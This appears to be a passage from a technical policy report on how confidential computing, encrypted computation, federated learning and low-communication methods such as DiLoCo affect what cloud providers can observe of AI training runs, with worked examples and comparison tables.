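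By a rough calculation, exchanging gradients at that speed could take 2.5 seconds, compared with about ten seconds for each training step in the example. This assumes that 64 chips share each copy of the 400-billion-weight model, so each chip handles 12.5 gigabytes of the 800-gigabyte gradient. The standard exchange requires a chip to send about twice its share, or 25 gigabytes. Software could hide some of the delay by running the exchange while the chips calculate, and exchanging gradients less often would reduce it. Asad and Grunseid did not measure training across several machines, so the actual slowdown is unknown.

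NVIDIA's latest design, the Vera Rubin NVL72, enlarges the protected area. NVIDIA describes it as one protected environment spanning the 72 AI chips in a rack, with encrypted links between them. The rack's main processor supports confidential computing, whereas NVIDIA's comparison lists no such support for Grace, the processor in the previous generation of racks. The new system also uses TDISP, a standard for admitting devices such as network cards to the protected area. Asad and Grunseid expect TDISP to make direct transfers possible again where both the AI chip and the network card support it.

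NVIDIA advertises the rack as available, and its *Confidential AI Solutions* lists Rubin among the platforms that support confidential computing, but the release notes for the first full version of the container software do not include Rubin. At 72 chips per rack, a run on 10,000 chips would fill about 140 racks, and the traffic between them would also need protection.

### What the provider's instruments still show

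Protected mode removes some of the readings that a provider could use to classify or count a customer's work. NVIDIA's chips disable their performance counters in full protected mode because the counters record the chip's activity in enough detail to reveal something about the program. A separate mode for software developers leaves them on. Nertney and Mandakolathur add that the management controller, a small extra computer that technicians use to service a machine, can obtain only anonymous information about the health of each AI chip.

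Without the counters, a provider can account for compute less precisely because it has less evidence of utilisation and number format, the two facts it cannot determine from billing records.

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, which uses the chip's standard readings, is also harder to use in protected mode. The chip's driver then runs inside the customer's virtual machine, so the provider would have to rely on the customer for any reading that comes through the driver.

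Measurements from outside the machine do not have this weakness because they need no data from the chip. Examples are Gargiulo and Kulp's probe around the power cables and the meter that Kimpson and colleagues proposed for a whole data centre. Asad and Grunseid found that protected mode did not raise power consumption and sometimes lowered it. In the inference test with unmodified software, the chip spent more time waiting and drew 543 watts instead of 687. Such changes could affect a classifier trained on unprotected chips, but a protected training run still alternates between calculating and exchanging results, so its power consumption should keep a recognisable rhythm.

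### Computing on data that stay encrypted

Two mathematical techniques, homomorphic encryption and multiparty computation, let a provider process data without holding it in readable form. Neither needs special hardware, but both are far slower than confidential computing.

Homomorphic encryption scrambles numbers in a way that preserves arithmetic. In a toy version, much too weak for real use, the customer chooses 1,001 as its secret key. To encrypt a digit, it adds a random multiple of 10 and a random multiple of the key. The digit 3 might become 3 + 20 + (5 × 1,001) = 5,028, and 2 might become 2 + 10 + (8 × 1,001) = 8,020.

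The provider receives 5,028 and 8,020, adds them and returns 13,048. The customer divides by 1,001, finds a remainder of 35 and reads off the last digit, 5, which is the sum of 3 and 2. Multiplication also works. The product of the two encrypted numbers is 40,324,560, which leaves a remainder of 276 when divided by 1,001, and the last digit, 6, is the product of 3 and 2.

The random multiples of 10 act as noise that helps to conceal the digits, and the noise grows with every operation. If the provider multiplies the last result by 8,020 again, the remainder should be 276 × 12 = 3,312. But a remainder after division by 1,001 cannot exceed 1,000, so the customer finds 309 and reads a 9 instead of the 2 in the correct answer, 12. Practical schemes prevent such errors by limiting the number of operations or by periodically refreshing the encrypted numbers, a slow procedure called bootstrapping.

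Neural networks consist mostly of additions and multiplications, which homomorphic encryption allows on encrypted data, although other steps need approximations. *Secure Transformer Inference Made Non-interactive* (Zhang et al., 2025) reports running BERT, a 2018 language model with about 110 million weights, on encrypted text in about 37 seconds per input with AI chips. A modern chip does the same work on readable text in a few milliseconds.

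Multiparty computation divides data among several parties so that none of them can read it alone. Suppose a customer wants two providers to add 3 and 2. The customer splits each number into two random-looking shares that add up to the number when the hundreds are dropped. The 3 becomes 58 and 45, which make 103, and the 2 becomes 91 and 11, which make 102. One provider adds 58 and 91 to get 149, then drops the hundred to get 49. The other adds 45 and 11 to get 56. The customer adds 49 and 56 to get 105, then drops the hundred to get 5.

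Each provider has seen only random numbers, though the two could recover the originals by pooling their shares. Multiplication is slower because the providers have to exchange messages, and a large neural network requires billions of multiplications for every token. *PUMA* (Dong et al., 2023) used this approach to run LLaMA-7B, a language model with about seven billion weights, and took around five minutes per token. An ordinary data-centre chip produces dozens of tokens a second with a model of that size, so the protected version was roughly 10,000 times slower.

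These figures are for finished models, and newer methods may have improved on them. Training involves more computation and is harder to protect. If training also slowed down 10,000-fold, the run that took 10,000 chips three and a half months would need 100 million chips to finish in the same time. The cloud provider would easily notice the scale of a leading training run hidden this way. It would also know the network's general design, because it has to know which operations to perform on the encrypted numbers.

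The main practical homomorphic encryption schemes rely on the unproved assumption that a problem called learning with errors is hard to solve. In this problem, an attacker tries to recover secret numbers from many equations that each contain a small random error. For speed, most schemes use a version in which the equations have a regular structure, which might give an attacker another weakness to exploit. A provider with a fast enough method of solving the equations could read the data.

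### Rules about scale and rules about content

None of these techniques hides the customer's identity, chip-hours, power consumption or volume of network traffic. Encryption therefore weakens rules about content, such as the type of training data or the purpose of a model, far more than rules about scale.

The difference is clearest when a rule about content has a low compute threshold. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, Executive Order 14110 set the reporting threshold at 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general figure. At 34% utilisation, 38 of the faster H100s could reach that threshold in 90 days. Many ordinary customers rent that much capacity, so a provider could not use billing records to narrow the search to a handful. If the customers also used confidential computing, the provider could not check their data either, and would have to rely on what they said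 or on some form of proof from the protected hardware.

Self-managed encryption would remove the provider's option of looking inside a suspicious job, whether with the customer's permission or under a legal order. Providers do not routinely inspect training data today, so encryption would not disable an existing system of checks. The table compares what the provider could still see under each technique.

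| Technique | Stored data | Data during training | Customer's identity, chip-hours, power and traffic volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider-managed keys | Provider can decrypt | Readable in the machine's memory | Visible |
| Customer-managed keys in the provider's key service | Protected by the key service's access controls | Readable in the machine's memory | Visible |
| Keys kept outside the cloud | Hidden unless the customer allows use of the key | Readable in the machine's memory | Visible |
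| Encryption before upload | Hidden | Readable once the customer sends the key to the machine | Visible |
| Confidential computing with the customer's own keys | Hidden | Hidden, barring a flaw in the hardware or software | Visible, but without performance counters |
| Homomorphic encryption | Hidden | Hidden, though the network's general design is visible | Visible, with far more chip-hours |
| Multiparty computation | Hidden unless the parties pool their shares | Hidden unless the parties pool their shares, though the network's general design is visible | Visible to each provider for its own part, with far more chip-hours and traffic |

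## Federated learning across devices and institutions

Federated learning leaves data with the participants, who share only updates to the model, whereas encryption hides data from the owner of the machines. Google researchers introduced federated learning in 2016 to learn from photos and typed messages without collecting them. It matters for cloud oversight because most of the computing happens away from the server that coordinates the training.

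### One round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, set out the standard algorithm, federated averaging, which works in rounds. A coordinating server picks some of the participants and sends each one a copy of the current model. Each participant trains its copy on its own data, often for many steps, and returns the new weights. The server then averages what it receives, giving more influence to participants with more data:

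w_new = Σ (n_k / n) × w_k

Here w_k stands for the weights that participant k returns, n_k for the number of its training examples, and n for the total number of examples across the participants in that round.

Suppose two hospitals train a model that has a single weight, which starts at 2.0. Hospital A has 300 records and returns 2.4. Hospital B has 100 records and returns 1.2. The new weight is the average weighted by record count, (300/400 × 2.4) + (100/400 × 1.2) = 1.8 + 0.3 = 2.1. A plain average would be 1.8 and would give each of B's records three times the influence of each of A's.

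If every participant takes one step using all its data, the result is identical to one step of ordinary training on the pooled data, because the average of the participants' gradients is the gradient for the whole. Taking many steps before averaging reduces the number of rounds needed. In one experiment by McMahan and colleagues, a small network learning to read handwritten digits needed 626 rounds to reach 99% accuracy with one step per round, but only 18 with 1,200 steps per round. The copies drift apart during those steps, so their average is no longer exactly what pooled training would produce. Averaging works well only if all the copies start from the same weights. When McMahan and colleagues averaged two models that had started from different random weights, the combined model performed poorly.

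### Phones and institutions

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two settings. In "cross-device" learning, the participants are phones or other small devices, up to ten billion of them. Only a fraction are available at any time, most take part in a given project no more than once, and 5% or more of those in a round are likely to drop out. In "cross-silo" learning, the participants are two to 100 organisations, such as hospitals or banks, which take part in every round and rarely disconnect.

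Google's keyboard is the best-documented example on phones. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that reached about ten million phones a day, with at most about 10,000 taking part at once. A few hundred phones were enough for one round of training. Training a model to suggest the next word took 3,000 rounds over five days and used 600 million sentences from 1.5 million users. Training a similar model in a data centre was about seven times faster, but Google would have needed to collect text from another source.

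Hospitals have far more computing power and better connections than phones, but they have to agree on contracts, data formats and security. Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues (2026) report in *From Pilots to Production* that federations between institutions fail most often because of a lack of coordination among people and organisations.

### Masks that cancel

An update can reveal some of the data used to compute it. McMahan and colleagues give the example of a simple word-counting model, whose update shows exactly which words a user typed. Secure aggregation, a form of multiparty computation, lets the server add up the participants' updates without being able to read any individual update.

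Suppose phones A, B and C have the updates 5, 2 and 4. Each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. The masks are 30 for A and B, 71 for A and C, and 12 for B and C. In each pair, the first phone adds the mask to its update and the second subtracts it. Totals wrap around to stay between 0 and 99, so A's total of 106 becomes 6 and B's total of −16 becomes 84.

- A sends 5 + 30 + 71 = 106, which becomes 6.
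- B sends 2 − 30 + 12 = −16, which becomes 84.
- C sends 4 − 71 − 12 = −79, which becomes 21.

The server adds 6, 84 and 21 to get 111 and keeps the last two digits, 11, which is the sum of 5, 2 and 4. The masks cancel because each is added once and subtracted once. For a weighted average, each phone multiplies its weights by its number of examples before masking them, and also sends that number masked. The server then divides the total of the multiplied weights by the total number of examples.

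If C loses its connection before sending its message, its masks remain in the other two messages and make the total wrong. The phones therefore begin by splitting the secrets used to generate their masks into pieces and sharing the pieces with one another. If enough phones stay connected, they can send the server the pieces it needs to remove the leftover masks.

Since every pair of phones needs a mask, 1,000 phones would need almost 500,000 masks. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore limited each group to a few hundred phones, then added up the groups' totals. *DisAgg* (2026) describes a later version in which each phone shares masks with only some of the others, so the number of masks grows far more slowly as phones are added.

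The total can still reveal information about individual updates, especially in a small group. With two participants, each can subtract its own update from the total to get the other's. Participants can add random noise to their updates for more protection, but this tends to make the model less accurate. Kotevska and colleagues note that nobody has yet validated the newer, more efficient methods on very large systems.

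### What the coordinator's host can see

Coordination takes very little computing power. Averaging the participants' weights requires about two operations per weight for each participant, so combining four copies of a model with seven billion weights takes about 5.6 × 10^10 operations. Training the same model on one token takes about 4.2 × 10^10. In *Scalable Cross-Facility Federated Learning for Scientific Foundation Models on Multiple Supercomputers*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model of this size on more than 1,700 AI chips at four sites and coordinated the work from a cluster that had no AI chips.

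A cloud company that hosted only the coordinator would therefore see a small bill, connections from the participants' network addresses and, in each round, copies of the model going out and updates coming back. From these transfers it could count the rounds and participants and estimate the model's size. It could not estimate the total number of operations, because that depends on how many tokens the participants process between transfers. The training data would never reach its machines.

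A cloud company that read the coordinator's memory would obtain the shared model, unless the developer also used confidential computing. It could not read the participants' individual updates if they used secure aggregation. Even the coordinator's operator has no direct way to check that participants trained as agreed. However, *VerifiableFL* (Guo, Vaswani and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which each participant's hardware signs a record of its work, which adds less than 10% to training time.

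If the participants rent their chips, their own cloud companies hold the billing records for the missing computation, and each company's records cover one share of the training.

### Why phones cannot train a leading model

Google's next-word model had 1.4 million weights. The 400-billion-weight model in the earlier example is almost 300,000 times larger and would not fit on a phone. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, which holds the weight itself, its gradient and the running averages that steady the updates. At that rate, a phone with 12 gigabytes of free memory could train a model of about 750 million weights. The 400-billion-weight model would need 6.4 terabytes, the combined free memory of more than 500 such phones.

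Phones are too unreliable to train a model that is split between them. Google's software trained only while a phone was idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi, to avoid draining the battery or running up data charges. Even so, between 6% and 10% of phones dropped out of an average round. Federated averaging can ignore a missing phone if every phone has a whole copy of the model. If 500 phones each held a different part, the chance that all of them would last through a round would be practically zero, so every part would need several backups.

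Together, phones could supply enough raw computing power for the example. If each sustained 10^12 operations a second for eight hours a night, ten million phones could perform the 3.6 × 10^25 operations in about 125 nights. But Bonawitz and colleagues found that federated averaging could make efficient use of only hundreds of phones at once, and at that rate 500 phones would need almost 7,000 years.

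People type different things and take different photos, so their data are uneven, which slows the training further. McMahan and colleagues repeated their digit experiment with most participants holding examples of only two digits. Taking 1,200 steps per round then reduced the number of rounds from 483 to 173, a far smaller gain than with evenly mixed data.

Upload speed would rule out large models even if the phones had enough memory. A full update for a model with one billion weights, at 16 bits per weight, is 16 billion bits, which takes about 27 minutes to upload at 10 megabits per second. For 70 billion weights, the upload takes 31 hours. Google's keyboard models still typically took several thousand rounds to train, according to *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023). At 31 hours per round, the uploads for 3,000 rounds would take more than ten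 years.

### Compressed updates and adapters

Participants can shorten the upload by rounding the numbers in an update. NVIDIA's *Efficient Federated Learning in the Era of LLMs* describes software that sends updates at 8 or 4 bits per weight and restores the original format before averaging. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the upload time to about a quarter.

An adapter reduces it far more. The participants leave the original model unchanged and train a small set of additional weights that modify its behaviour. In a common design, the product of two thin grids of numbers replaces a full update to a large grid. For a grid of 8,192 by 8,192 weights, a full update contains 67 million numbers. Two grids of 8,192 by 16 contain about 262,000 in total, or 0.4% as many. The table shows the upload times at 10 megabits per second if the same ratio holds for the whole model.

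| Weights in the model | Full update, 16-bit | Full update, 4-bit | Adapter, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 27 minutes | 7 minutes | 6 seconds |
| 70 billion | 31 hours | 8 hours | 7 minutes |
| 400 billion | 7.4 days | 1.9 days | 42 minutes |

Adapters solve the upload problem, but each device still needs enough memory to run its data through the whole model. Even at 4 bits per weight, a 70-billion-weight model takes up 35 gigabytes. An adapter also needs an existing model to modify, so somebody must already have done the expensive part of the training.

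Federated learning has given good results for training adapters. *Toward Federated Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) reports a simulation in which several sites trained adapters to extract information from medical records. With up to five sites, the results were nearly identical to those of central training. With ten, accuracy scores fell by 3.9% for identifying medical terms and 7.5% for identifying the relations between them.

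Institutions have faster connections, so they can exchange full updates for larger models. At 10 gigabits per second, the 31-hour upload takes about two minutes. Kotevska and colleagues still expect full exchanges to become impractical for models with a trillion weights, which would require each site to send two terabytes per round.

### Volunteer computing

Home computers with gaming graphics chips are more powerful than phones, and volunteers have pooled them on a large scale. Folding@home, a project that simulates how proteins move, had about 280,000 graphics chips and 4.8 million ordinary processors at its peak. According to Kryś and colleagues, it was the first pool of computers to pass 10^18 operations a second, and the graphics chips supplied about 94% of that.

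At that speed, the example's training run would take a little over a year. About 2,500 of the example's 10,000 data-centre chips would sustain the same 10^18 operations a second.

Kryś and colleagues warn against converting the number directly, because training is a very different kind of work. Folding@home could give each volunteer a separate piece of a simulation and wait for the answer, whereas computers that train one model have to keep exchanging results. Woisetschläger, Erben and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning Priorities Under the European Union Artificial Intelligence Act*, put the speed of the links between chips in central training at more than 200 gigabytes per second. A home connection of 10 megabits per second is about 160,000 times slower. Memory also limits training, since a gaming chip with 32 gigabytes can train only about two billion weights by itself, at 16 bytes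 per weight.

### The largest language-model runs

Federated training of larger language models has therefore taken place mostly on data-centre chips. *Introducing FlowerLLM* (Lane, Sani and Iacob, 2024) announced a federated model with 1.3 billion weights in March 2024. *Photon* (Sani, Iacob and colleagues, 2024), from later that year, describes training a model with seven billion weights from scratch, using sites in Utah, Texas, Quebec and Maharashtra and a coordinator in England.

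The largest models since then come from US government laboratories, which have adapted existing models instead of starting from scratch. Li and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 2 to answer chemistry questions. Three nuclear weapons laboratories, Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, have further trained Llama 3 models on scientific papers. *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* (Sandia Lab News, 2025) announced their prototype, and *Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs* (Carlson, 2026) gives the training times.

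| Project | Model | Sites and chips | Comparison with central training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photon (2024) | 7 billion weights, from scratch | Four sites with eight H100s each | Perplexity of 13.8, against 16.6 |
| Li and colleagues (2026) | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | Four sites with more than 1,700 chips from three manufacturers | None |
| Weapons laboratories (2025–26) | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | Three sites with NVIDIA and AMD chips | 28 hours, against 45 at one site; no quality scores |
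| Weapons laboratories (2025–26) | Llama 3.1, 70 billion weights | Three sites with NVIDIA and AMD chips | No federated time or quality scores |

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. Sani and colleagues report that Photon beat central training given the same computing resources, but also that it needed 1.9 times as much computing time to reach the same perplexity. These two results are hard to reconcile. Photon still finished sooner, in 96 hours against 148, but only because the central method ran over a 10-gigabit link and spent 97 hours on communication. Inside one data centre with a fast network, central training would have taken closer to 51 hours. The sites also had similar data, because Sani and colleagues had randomly divided a single collection of web pages among them.

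Li and colleagues set a harder test by giving each site a different kind of chemistry problem. After eight rounds, the shared model had a lower error across all the problems than any site's own model. There was no centrally trained model for comparison, so the loss in quality from federated training is unknown. Li and colleagues had to reserve all four supercomputers in advance, because jobs of this size typically waited more than 100 hours in the queue on one of them.

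The weapons laboratories finished sooner than a single site because three sites were working at once. With no delays, the 8-billion-weight model would have taken about 15 hours instead of 28. Carlson notes that the total can include time spent in queues. In August 2026, he listed the 70-billion-weight federated run as unfinished. A month later, Kotevska and colleagues included that model among those tested but gave no result for its quality. They say the laboratories have since used the system on classified machines to train models on their own data.

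EuroHPC JU's *Federated Core Training of Large Language Models* describes a plan to train a European model with 27 billion weights on public supercomputers from August 2025, but no published result is known. Careful comparisons with central training tend to use much smaller models. For example, *Evaluating Federated Pre-Training* (2026) uses one with 16 million weights.

All these projects used far less compute than a leading model requires. Training a 70-billion-weight model on two passes through the laboratories' two billion tokens would take about 1.7 × 10^21 operations, roughly 1/20,000 of the operations in the example training run. Meta had already done nearly all of that model's training in its own data centres.

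## Training one model across distant data centres

Federated averaging lets participants train for many steps between exchanges. Since 2023, researchers have adapted the idea to train language models from scratch on widely separated groups of data-centre chips. The data can usually be moved freely, and the main obstacle is the slow link between the groups.

### Why ordinary training needs fast links

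In data-parallel training, the sites must average their gradients before any of them can take the next step, so a slow link delays everyone.

Suppose two sites train a model with 10 billion weights over a link of 1 gigabit per second, and each step takes 10 seconds to compute. At 16 bits per weight, a gradient contains 160 billion bits and takes 160 seconds to send. A full step therefore lasts 170 seconds, and the chips are idle for 94% of it. If the sites exchange their results only once every 500 steps, they compute for 5,000 seconds and wait for 160, so the chips are idle about 3% of the time.

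*Decentralized Training Looms* (Long 2024) gives the speed of typical internet links as about 200 megabits per second, compared with about 500 gigabits per second inside a data centre. According to Long, whose start-up Pluralis works on internet training, the consensus in 2024 was that this gap made training large models over the internet infeasible. He disagreed, partly because methods that exchange results less often already existed.

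With those methods, however, the copies diverge between exchanges, as they do in federated averaging, so the sites need a good way to combine them.

### How DiLoCo combines the sites' work

The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", which Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, developed at Google DeepMind. As in federated averaging, every site trains a copy of the shared weights, w, for H steps and arrives at its own weights, w_i. DiLoCo uses AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, for these steps. The k sites then average their changes:

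Δ = (1/k) × Σ (w_i − w)

An "outer" optimiser applies this average to the shared weights. Simply adding Δ to w would be federated averaging. DiLoCo instead uses Nesterov momentum, which also takes earlier rounds into account:

m_new = βm + Δ

w_new = w + α(Δ + βm_new)

Here m is a running total of past changes, β sets how slowly old changes fade, and α is the size of the outer step. Suppose a weight starts at 2.0, and two sites move it to 2.4 and 2.2. The average change is 0.3. With β = 0.9, α = 0.4 and no earlier rounds, the shared weight rises by 0.4 × (0.3 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.228. If the average change is 0.3 again in the next round, m grows to 0.57 and the shared weight rises by 0.325. Changes that continue in the same direction therefore produce larger steps, while changes that keep reversing partly cancel out.

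Douillard and colleagues tested DiLoCo on a model with 150 million weights, which they first trained in the ordinary way for 24,000 steps. Eight workers then took 64,000 steps each, exchanging results every 500 steps, and reached a perplexity of 15.02. Data-parallel training with the same data and compute reached a worse perplexity, 15.30, while communicating 500 times as often. A single worker that took eight times as many steps reached 14.72, the best of the three, but needed eight times as long.

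Extending the gap between exchanges from 50 steps to 1,000 raised perplexity by only 2.9%. Adding workers brought diminishing returns. A run with 64 workers used eight times as much compute as one with eight, but perplexity fell only from 15.02 to 14.96.

DiLoCo still needs fast links within each site, because each site trains a whole copy of the model. Training the 400-billion-weight model takes 6.4 terabytes of memory, which would fill the memory of 80 H100s, at 80 gigabytes each. The outer optimiser needs additional memory, most of which can be outside the AI chips. A developer could therefore replace one huge cluster with several smaller ones, but not with thousands of single chips.

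### Smaller and smoother exchanges

The original DiLoCo sends nothing for hundreds of steps and then sends the whole model's changes at once, while the chips wait. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) instead divides the model into fragments and exchanges them one at a time, lets the chips continue training while a fragment is in transit, and rounds each number in the exchange to 4 bits.

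In the two-site example, rounding reduces the transfer from 160 seconds to 40. If the sites divide the model into eight fragments, each takes 5 seconds to send, less than one 10-second training step, so the chips need not wait.

Douillard and colleagues compared Streaming DiLoCo with data-parallel training on a model with one billion weights and 25 billion tokens of text. With two copies of the model, Streaming DiLoCo exchanged 1.1 terabytes of data instead of 441, because the copies communicated a hundredth as often and sent a quarter as many bits each time. They estimated that training over a 1-gigabit link would take 53 minutes instead of 109 hours. The final loss, which measures error in predicting unseen text, was 2.66 for Streaming DiLoCo and 2.67 for data-parallel training.

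The three changes may depend on one another. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) describes a test of the overlap without the fragments, on a model with 1.5 billion weights. Training broke down after about 900 steps with one group of settings and about 500 with another, apparently because exchanging everything at once, with a delay, disturbs the model more than exchanging a small part.

Another approach is to send only the largest changes. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues, 2025) introduced SparseLoCo, which does this using 2 bits per change. Each site adds its unsent changes to a local backlog, which shrinks by 5% each round so that old information fades. For example, a weight that changes by 0.04 every round builds up a backlog of 0.51 after 20 rounds, so the site then sends it ahead of a weight that changes by 0.50 every round.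 The backlog also has much the same effect as DiLoCo's momentum, so SparseLoCo drops the momentum.

The table shows the results for a model with 512 million weights and eight sites. DiLoCo and SparseLoCo exchanged changes every 15 steps.

| Method | Size of one update | Exchanges | Total sent per site | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel training | 1.02 GB | 2,445 | 2.5 TB | 2.69 |
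| DiLoCo, 8-bit | 512 MB | 163 | 84 GB | 2.76 |
| SparseLoCo, largest 3.12% of changes | 17 MB | 163 | 2.8 GB | 2.70 |
| SparseLoCo, largest 0.78% of changes | 5 MB | 163 | 0.9 GB | 2.79 |

SparseLoCo came close to ordinary training with about 1/900 of the traffic when it kept 3.12% of the changes. Keeping only 0.78% saved little more traffic in absolute terms and made the model clearly worse.

### Sites that fail or run at different speeds

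Even with small exchanges, the fastest site has to wait for the slowest, and one broken site can stop the run. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google, describes a system that avoids this. Each group of chips trains at its own pace and exchanges fragments of the model with a central synchroniser, which runs on ordinary processors. The synchroniser can proceed with an update from a single group, but it waits briefly for others if it has time. It gives more weight to groups that have processed more text. A failed group can rejoin later by copying the current state from another group.

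The Google team simulated failures in a system of 1.2 million chips, each of which breaks down once a year on average, so that one fails about every 26 seconds. With eight groups, the system spent 88% of its time on useful training, compared with 58% for conventional training that can continue on the surviving chips. A model with five billion weights reached nearly the same test scores under both methods. The team simulated the failures and the number of chips but actually trained the models, using far fewer chips.

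In a test with two kinds of Google's TPU chips, waiting for every group reduced useful time to 84%. Not waiting at all kept the chips busy, but the average score on image tasks fell from 37.6 to 25.7. With the short wait, the chips stayed busy and the score recovered to 37.0. A developer could therefore combine old and new chips in one run without slowing the new ones to the speed of the old.

### What extra sites cost in quality

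*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* provides the most systematic evidence on quality. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) trained models of nine sizes, using up to eight copies that exchanged changes every 30 steps. For each size, the total amount of text was the same however many copies processed it. The table shows how DiLoCo's final loss differed from that of data-parallel training. A plus sign means DiLoCo's loss was higher, so its model was worse.

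| Weights in the model | One copy | Two copies | Four copies | Eight copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not reported |

Each extra copy of the model makes the result worse, but the effect is smaller for larger models. DiLoCo with one copy beats ordinary training because the outer optimiser helps even when there is nothing to combine. In the larger models, this gain is enough to offset the loss from adding a second copy.

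Closing a small gap in loss can take a lot of compute, because loss falls slowly as models grow. On the curve Charles and colleagues fitted to ordinary training, closing a gap of 1.1% takes about 12% more weights and 12% more text, or 26% more compute. A gap of 0.3% takes about 6% more compute. A developer that split a run among four large sites would probably accept that increase.

It is unclear whether the penalty disappears in even larger models. For four copies, it was about 0.3% at both 2.4 billion and 10 billion weights, so it had stopped shrinking. The fitted curves imply that four copies should have slightly outperformed ordinary training at 10 billion. One possible reason for the mismatch is that Charles and colleagues used predicted settings for the largest models instead of tuning them.

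Runs with thousands of participants would need much more compute. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses the same experiments to estimate that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the compute, so matching the original result takes 1.5 times as much. If every eightfold increase in sites has the same effect, a run with 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a central one, because 10,000 is about 8^4.4 and 1.5^4.4 is about 6. This is a rough guess, since no run in the study trained more than eight copies.

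### Public training runs over the internet

Several groups have used these methods to train models on machines that different people contribute. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe the largest such run, which produced a model with 72 billion weights. They used the same software to test this model, earlier internet-trained models and some conventional ones. In the table, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the sensible continuation of a text. The operation counts assume six operations per weight per token.

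| Model | Where it trained | Weights | Tokens | Operations | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6.0 × 10^22 | 32.7% | 70.3% |
| Consilience | Internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 24.2% | 63.7% |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1% | 80.6% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Central cluster | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^22 | 41.7% | 76.2% |
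| LLM360 K2 | Central cluster | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10^23 | 65.5% | 82.9% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Central cluster | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 65.6% | 84.3% |

INTELLECT-1 was trained with DiLoCo on up to 14 machines, with 112 H100s in total. The machines trained for about 38 minutes at a time, then exchanged 8-bit updates for about eight minutes, so they spent 82% of the time computing. The organisers approved each participant. The finished model scored well below LLaMA-2-7B, a smaller model whose training took 40% more compute. Consilience, from the start-up Nous Research, did no better than guessing on MMLU despite using almost five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1.

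Anyone with at least eight B200 chips could join the training run for Covenant-72B without approval, and participants earned rewards through Bittensor, a blockchain network. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run, with an average of 17 and a maximum of 20 per round. To guard against useless or dishonest work, a program called a validator tested whether a participant's update reduced the model's error on a small sample of text. It also compared the improvement on the text assigned to that participant with the improvement on other text, which helped expose anyone who copied another participant's update.

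Covenant-72B came closer to decentralised training than INTELLECT-1 did, but the run still had central points. The validator chose which updates to include, and participants exchanged them through storage they rented from Cloudflare, a large American internet company.

Participants used SparseLoCo and exchanged updates every 30 steps. For each block of 4,096 weights, a participant sent the 64 largest changes. Each change needed 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position in the block. A block therefore needed 896 bits instead of 131,072 at full 32-bit precision, which gives the reported compression of 146 times.

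Lidin and colleagues report that participants trained for 20 minutes per round and then exchanged updates in 70 seconds, with limits of 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads. These figures are inconsistent if the limits applied to each participant. A compressed update for 72 billion weights is about 2 gigabytes, which would take more than two minutes to upload, and downloading updates from 19 others would take another ten minutes. The chips would then have been busy for roughly 60% of the time, not the reported 94.5%. The limits may instead have applied to each chip's connection, which would bring the calculated exchange time much closer to the reported 70 seconds.

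Covenant-72B's test scores are encouraging. It used a little over half the compute of LLaMA-2-70B, beat it on MMLU and trailed it on HellaSwag. The comparison is not controlled, because Covenant-72B had newer training data and finished with a short phase on selected material, including instructions, code and mathematics. LLaMA-2-70B dates from 2023, so matching it in 2026 did not bring training over the internet close to the leading models.

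*Agora* (2026) describes a training run that used home computers. It produced Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion weights trained on 500 billion tokens. Over 40 days, 330 contributors' machines took part, most of them with consumer graphics chips, alongside a few machines belonging to the organisers. Few of the contributors' chips could train the whole model alone, so each held a few of its layers and passed intermediate results to the next machine. The designers restricted the form of those results to shrink them to about a hundredth of their usual size.

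The training loss stayed close to that of a central run. But the whole project took about 2.6 × 10^22 operations, less than half as many as INTELLECT-1. About 19 of the data-centre chips in the earlier example could do that much work in 40 days. No public internet run larger than Covenant-72B appears to have finished by December 2026.

### The distance to the frontier

Training Covenant-72B took about 1/75 of the compute in the 400-billion-weight example and about 1/20 of the European Union's threshold. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated in December 2025 that the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth as much compute as the largest models, such as xAI's Grok 4.

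Epoch AI estimated that Templar, the network that trained Covenant-72B, ran at 9 × 10^17 operations per second, about 1/300 of the speed of a leading data centre. The run's own figures suggest less than a tenth of that speed. In each round, 20 participants processed about 236 million tokens in a little over 21 minutes, which for a model with 72 billion weights is about 8 × 10^16 operations per second. The reason for the difference is unclear. At the lower speed, training the 400-billion-weight example would take about 14 years.

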